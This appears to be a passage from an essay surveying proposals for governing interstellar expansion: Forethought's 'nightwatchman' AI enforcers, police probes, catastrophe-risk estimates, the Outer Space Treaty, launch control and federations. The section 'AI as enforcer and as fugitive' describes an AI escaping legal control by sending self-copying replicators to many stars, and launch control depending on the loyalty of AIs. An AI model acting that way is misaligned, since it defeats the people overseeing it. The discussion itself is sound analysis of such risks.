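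Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that one decision-maker could set the probes' programming permanently. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by the research group Forethought, develops a similar idea. It proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of prohibitions at the destination. This "nightwatchman" would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, monitor the colony's industry and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Forethought favours local enforcement because neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a crime, and might then prefer not to intervene.

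If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony. Forethought suggests using different designs, but recognises that each new design adds another chance of a serious flaw. If each of 20 designs had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 18%, although each flaw would affect only some of the colonies.

### Would free settlements fight?

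A dominant group might want to prevent escape simply to keep its power. A better justification would be that escape endangers everyone else. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres in 2018, argued that settling space could lead to catastrophic wars. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Danaher 2018) reconstructed the argument. Hobbes held that people without a common power to restrain them fall into war, because they compete for resources, fear one another and want a reputation for strength. Torres thought that no such power, or Leviathan, could work across space. Settlers would diverge into different species, distance would prevent shared institutions, and new weapons would be too destructive for deterrence to be reliable. Torres concluded that humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible.

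Police probes might be the Leviathan that Torres considered impossible, since they carry their orders with them and don't need direction from a distant capital. But if Torres is right that nothing can keep order at such distances, a dominant group could not police the universe, even though the danger gives it a reason to.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputed the danger itself. He argued that aggression is a product of natural selection and that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection are likely to leave it behind. Plunder would make little sense, because defenders could destroy the planets and asteroids an attacker wanted, and there would be billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He also dismissed the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million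 years and the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

Ćirković's point about plunder is more convincing than his prediction about aggression. We know very little about the motives of beings that far in the future, and he accepted that a violent political or religious movement might emerge. The energy figure rules out only the crudest kind of weapon, since killing everyone in a galaxy would not require moving its stars.

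Ćirković objected on moral grounds that Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where rivals are much easier to reach. He blamed the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. The objection applies even more directly to police probes, because Torres wanted people to stay at home, while a dominant group that expanded first would enforce its rules everywhere.

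Danaher thought isolation would make war less likely, because distant colonies would not compete for the same resources and would have little reason to care about one another. The case for prevention is also in tension with itself, because police can hold their stars only if defence is easier than attack, and in that case other settlements can protect themselves from fugitives too. Policing everyone is justified only if the danger is one that a well-defended settlement cannot keep out, or one that stays inside the fugitives' own settlement.

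### One settlement among millions

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argued that such dangers exist. His examples include hostile self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. It would take only one reckless or malicious settlement to start something like this. If each of $n$ independent settlements has a small chance $p$ of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does so within $t$ years is

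$$P = 1-(1-p)^{nt}.$$

If each of a hundred million settlements had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophe each year, one would happen about every 10,000 years on average, and the chance of at least one within 50,000 years would be more than 99%.

Stone therefore wanted a system of government that spreads ahead of settlers or with them, observes anything that could lead to such a disaster, and cannot be overthrown. He admitted this had "very authoritarian vibes". One commenter replied that a superintelligence would already control any civilisation able to settle other stars. Stone thought the first interstellar mission might launch before then, although he accepted that a later, faster one could probably catch up.

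Small risks add up quickly in this calculation, but it depends on $p$ staying above zero. Stone put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. If physics rules it out, no number of settlements will make it happen. The risk might also fall as settlements learn. If it halved every thousand years in the example above, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 13%.

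Even vacuum decay, which would spread at light speed, could never reach home from a settlement too distant ever to signal home. A dominant group concerned only with its own safety would therefore not need to police settlements that far away, although those settlements would still be a danger to one another.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, thought that some settlements would survive because they had cut themselves off. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology can travel as information, but somebody has to receive it. People who leave for religious or moral reasons might refuse all contact, and if there were enough settlements, only a few would need to survive for humanity to have a long future. On this view, fugitives improve humanity's chances of survival, and a dominant group that stopped every escape would remove that protection.

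A commenter objected that an automated killer probe needs no receiver and would be far easier to send than a human colony. Rendall answered that few attackers would have a motive to hunt down hermits, and that the defenders might see a probe coming. He was arguing mainly about settlements within the solar system, and interstellar distances would give defenders more time. He conceded that isolation might not protect anyone from vacuum decay.

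Isolation does not protect people from mistreatment by their own settlement, a danger that, unlike vacuum decay, requires no new physics. Forethought considers this danger a major reason for local enforcement, because if defence is easy, a cruel civilisation could cause suffering on an enormous scale and outsiders could not stop it.

### Freedom to leave

Cockell distinguished external tyranny, which outsiders impose on a group, from internal tyranny, which arises within it. Fleeing can end external tyranny but may well make internal tyranny worse. In *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008), he argued that the usual buffers against tyranny are weaker or missing in space. His later *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that vast distances encourage social isolation and self-sufficiency, which help tyranny to emerge. The isolation that protects Rendall's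 settlements from outsiders could therefore also protect the settlements' rulers.

People living under a new tyrant in an unpoliced universe could in theory flee again, but they would need a launcher and a great deal of energy, which the rulers of a small settlement could easily deny them.

Under universal policing, no one could leave the system, not even people who had done nothing wrong. Cockell pointed out that settlers have trouble telling restrictions they need to survive from needless coercion. Police probes would make this harder, because settlers might have no way to check whether the disaster the probes were meant to prevent was even possible.

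Forethought accepts that its proposal conflicts with some ideas of freedom, privacy and self-determination. It would probably oppose nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code, and it suggests that they might switch themselves off once galaxies can no longer affect one another. Under its rules, people could still leave a colony if they took a copy of the nightwatchman with them, so they could escape a local ruler but not the universal code. A nightwatchman could also protect their right to leave, if its code included one. The police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg described would have the simpler task of preventing unauthorised settlement. They would stop a tyrant's victims as well as criminals, unless someone had authorised the journey.

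## Governing expansion before departure, including expansion by AI

On paper, the law still applies to people who move to another star. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty covers all of outer space, and Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, counts 110 parties, including every state that can reach space. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and private bodies do there, and private activities need the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registered a spacecraft keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the craft and its personnel. Neither article has a distance limit, so a fugitive group in a registered ship would still be under its state's jurisdiction on the far side of the galaxy, even though it had escaped enforcement.

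The text is less clear about self-replicating probes. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over launched objects on its registry. It also protects the ownership of things constructed on a celestial body, but doesn't give any state jurisdiction over them. If one probe builds another at a distant star, no state clearly has jurisdiction over the second probe unless it is registered. The article also covers an object's "personnel", but that term does not obviously include settlers' children. States could close these gaps by agreeing on new definitions, but they could not shorten the delay.

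### Two centuries late

Suppose a settlement 100 light-years away breaks a rule. News of it reaches home 100 years later. A police ship that leaves at once at 80% of light speed needs another 125 years, so it arrives 225 years after the violation. That is about seven times as long as Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The settlers would see the launch 25 years before the ship arrived and could use that time to prepare.

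Faster ships could bring the police there at most 25 years sooner. At 80% of light speed, they would arrive 2.25 years after a violation for every light-year of distance. A settlement more than about 14 light-years away could therefore finish a swarm before the police came, if it had a planet like Mercury and started building when it broke the rule.

A government supervising such a settlement would learn of events a century after they happened. Haqq-Misra thinks it is unclear what continuing supervision would require even for long missions within the Solar System. Article XII lets representatives of other states visit installations on celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but he doubts that a state could send a representative to another star.

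The treaty would also obstruct pre-emptive expansion. Article I guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and Article II forbids states to appropriate them by occupation. A state that stationed police probes at other stars to keep everyone out would violate Article I and probably Article II. Article IV bans military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. Haqq-Misra writes that, on a strict reading, interstellar missions could carry no weapons at all, but in empty space the text bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A state could also withdraw from the treaty. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, before a ship launched on the day of the notice could have travelled one light-year.

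### Control of launches

Governments at home have their best chance of enforcing rules before a ship leaves. States already authorise launches from their territory, and Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes them liable for damage that the launched objects cause to other states. Interstellar launchers should be easier to police than today's rockets because they are so large, and whoever runs the Dyson swarm that powers them could withhold the energy.

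Launch control has to work every time, however, because one replicator is enough for an escape. If the chance of an unauthorised launch were 1% per century, a breach would be more likely than not within 7,000 years. Every authorised settlement could also build launchers that people at home have no way to control. Launch control can therefore give people time to agree on rules, but they would still need the rules.

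Delaying expansion would sacrifice little if everybody waited. Ord estimates that about 1,500 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would slip out of reach over 500 years. The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney would put off settling space for at least several centuries, according to Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*. Forethought would also delay the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules, and perhaps until technology was close to its limits and they knew which dangers to guard against. But a group that waits while a rival launches could lose almost everything to it, so a moratorium would keep losses small only if its members could detect and stop anyone who broke it.

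### Agreements

In his 2018 report, Sandberg found that large-scale settlement need not waste much of the universe's resources. But he warned that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so settlers who lose contact without good ground rules could waste a great deal through conflict or by using resources too early.

States could start with modest rules. *How to make the future better* suggests non-binding agreements or widespread norms, which could be temporary or conditional. For example, a rule on resources outside the Solar System might take effect only after an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) had begun, or after the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more easily than an immediate ban, because they would give up nothing until the condition was met.

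Haqq-Misra gives reasons not to expect much more. He proposes three practical limits, based on earlier attempts to share sovereignty:

- Major spacefaring states will oppose any new body with authority over them.
- They will not all accept compulsory sharing of resources.
- New space treaties will attract too few of them to matter as international law.

No country that can launch spacecraft is a party to the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have made the Moon "the common heritage of mankind". The United States and several other countries have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it gave an international authority control over seabed resources.

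Haqq-Misra calls these limits a working hypothesis, and there is little evidence for them. Both examples are largely about sharing wealth. A government that refuses to share seabed minerals might still accept a ban on launching replicators if the ban also bound its rivals.

Even when a partner in another galaxy is willing to make an agreement, it is hard to check that they are keeping it. Forethought imagines a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to devote some of his resources to computing pleasant experiences, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, the two kinds of computing might look the same. If Andy cheats, Earl might keep up his side of the trade for two million years before he finds out, and Andy's other trading partners might take even longer to hear of it. The threat of ending cooperation, which deters cheating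 in many agreements on Earth, would therefore be much less effective.

### A federation of settlements

Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees with Deudney that anarchic expansion would be dangerous, but he would rather govern expansion than postpone it. He would begin by strengthening the United Nations bodies that deal with space. The UN could put its disused Trusteeship Council in charge of human activities in space, which would in principle give those activities the same standing as the work of the Security Council. He also suggests a world space agency. He wants an eventual federal world government that grows into an interplanetary one and leaves local matters to its members.

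Every colony would join the federation when it was founded, so local rulers would find it hard to take away their people's rights. Crawford's model is the United States, which has added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian.

Crawford answers the objection that the Solar System is too big for a federation by comparing how long messages take. A signal from Earth reaches Mars in at most 20 minutes and Pluto in about five hours, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. This is a good argument for the Solar System, and Crawford applies it only there. A federation of the stars looks hopeless by the same comparison. If the letter took three weeks, a federation with the same delay could extend three light-weeks from its capital, and the nearest star is more than 70 times that distance away.

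Crawford treats the Civil War as the one significant exception to a record of peace between the American states, but the Union survived because it also had an army that could reach the states that had seceded. If a settlement a hundred light-years away seceded, the settlers would have at least two centuries to arm themselves before a federation's troops could arrive. The federation could give them a constitution and local courts, but would have to rely on them to keep both.

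Deudney fears that rival worlds in space would push a world government on Earth towards tyranny. Crawford replies that colonies inside the federation would not be an outside threat, and that federal checks and balances would restrain its leaders. This reply is weaker for distant settlements, because they could leave the federation whenever they liked. Crawford also dismisses Deudney's comparison with failed attempts to federate the British Empire as rather forced. The comparison seems less forced for a federation spread across several stars, because its members would be much more isolated than any colony was from London.

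### Harvesting without settlers

Another approach is to use the resources of other stars without letting anyone live there independently. Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) considers this as a way to avoid the catastrophes he had warned about earlier. He reasons that such a catastrophe becomes inevitable only if there are many actors, they are powerful, and their values diverge. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

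Limiting how much each settlement could own would reduce its power, and an enforcer with more resources than anyone else could uphold the limits. But settlements might combine their resources, so the enforcer would have to watch their communications and draw their borders. Stone admits that this control is in deep tension with free will. Sending only machines would leave no independent settlers to restrain.

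Bringing harvested resources home would be slow or take a lot of energy. Accelerating a kilogram to 10% of light speed takes about 0.5% of the energy in its mass, which is more than two-thirds of what a kilogram of hydrogen releases when it fuses into helium. Accelerating it to 1% of light speed takes less than a hundredth of that fusion energy, but a cargo from 100 light-years away would then take 10,000 years to arrive. The expansion of the universe makes the return trip impossible from most of the volume that fast machines could reach.

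The machines could instead use the resources where they found them. Stone suggests that they might run computations that generate happiness. Each star would then need an AI to manage it, and these AIs might diverge just as settlers would. To counter this, Stone proposes giving every star the same AI and updating it from a central location, though he recognises that the centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. He also expects any plan made now to be very bad, and thinks a superintelligence would replace it if people could align one with their goals.

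### The builder that carries its rules

In the 2013 design, an AI controls each replicator. If the designers can make that AI follow rules reliably, it will follow them wherever the replicator goes, and nobody will have to chase the replicator to enforce them.

An AI could preserve its rules for much longer than a human institution could, because machines can compare and repair exact copies. Suppose a stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each year. A single copy would last about a million years on average. An AI with three copies could compare them every year and replace any damaged copy with the version that the other two shared. It would lose the rules only if at least two copies failed in the same year. For a small annual chance of corruption $p$, the probability of that is about

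$$3p^2 = 3\times10^{-12},$$

or once in more than 300 billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a shared software fault or a large enough burst of radiation could still destroy all three. Forethought thinks that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which engineers have proved mathematically to meet its specification, may eventually provide the perfect reliability its enforcers would need. It accepts that nobody can achieve this today.

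The same process would preserve any bad rule the designers wrote, because every copy would contain it and the AI would restore it whenever damage removed it. Preserving a rule's wording may also be easier than settling what it means. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the plan's space governance supplement, from which Forethought took the nightwatchman idea, treats torture and slavery as hard to define. It is unresolved, for example, what exactly counts as a negative experience, so an AI could preserve the text of a ban on torture perfectly and still fail to protect some beings that can suffer.

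Home could try to send a correction, since light overtakes any probe. A correction sent $d$ years after launch reaches a destination $L$ light-years away before a probe travelling at a fraction $v$ of light speed if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right) > d.$$

If a probe travels at 80% of light speed to a destination 100 light-years away, home has 25 years after launch to send a correction that will reach it before it arrives. For Andromeda, home has 625,000 years. The probe would need a receiver good enough to pick up the signal. Later corrections could still reach the builder after it arrives, but by then it might have acted on a bad rule.

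Some settlements would also be so distant that a correction from home could reach them but no reply could ever return. Nobody at home would know whether the correction had worked or whether the original rule had caused harm.

A builder that accepts corrections might also accept forged ones. Forethought wants its nightwatchmen to take updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Making the code harder to change would help protect it from rogue groups, but making it too hard could block moral progress indefinitely. After a million years, it may also be unclear who counts as a legitimate authority.

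### AI as enforcer and as fugitive

An AI enforcer at the settlement would cut the 225-year delay to almost nothing. It may be the only practical way for a state to supervise its nationals continuously at another star. It could also make long-distance bargains possible, because an AI nightwatchman in Andromeda could check whether Andy was keeping his promise to Earl. Forethought thinks its proposal involves close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, and is less restrictive than having an AI make every important decision.

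But a mistake in an enforcer's rules would be harder to fix than a mistake in a builder's. Settlers might be able to reprogram or shut down a faulty builder, but not an enforcer designed to overpower anyone who interfered with it.

An AI might also try to escape legal control, and it is much better suited to this than a sect or a criminal gang. Humans would need life support for the journey or machines that could recreate people at the end of it. An AI needs only the 30-gram replicator, which has to carry a controlling AI anyway. The AI could wait out a trip of millions of years and send copies of itself to many stars.

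Under the Outer Space Treaty, a fleeing AI would most naturally count as part of a launched object. The state whose territory or facility it left from would be liable for damage it did to other states. That gives governments a reason to guard their launchers, but AIs would probably run the launchers and the swarm that powered them. Control over launches would then depend on the loyalty of those AIs, which would also have the best opportunity to leave.

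### How soon the rules might be needed

In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg allowed a few millennia for AI and self-replicating machines. The AI may come much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

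Their forecast appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It drew on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

AI might quickly design the probes and launchers we lack, but somebody would still have to build and test them. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) describes a self-copying probe as far beyond our capabilities, and points out that even the simplest bacterium can grow while our machines cannot. In the Mercury calculation, the 31-year total depends mostly on the five years needed to turn rock into working collectors. Better designs would shorten the project only if they sped up that step. Halving it would cut the total to about 16 years.

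Once such growth began, a small lead would matter a great deal. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued that a one-year gap would be decisive, but that no such gap would arise between groups that had the technology, because none of them would choose to wait. However, one group might get the technology a year before the others. At the growth rate in the Mercury calculation, its industry would be about 3.6 times as large as its nearest rival's. If both kept growing at that rate until the planet ran out, the leader would get nearly four-fifths of the swarm and could then dictate the rules for leaving. Rivals who want a say in those rules would need an agreement before the growth starts. Crawford expects his federation to take the rest of the century to develop, so it could easily come too late.
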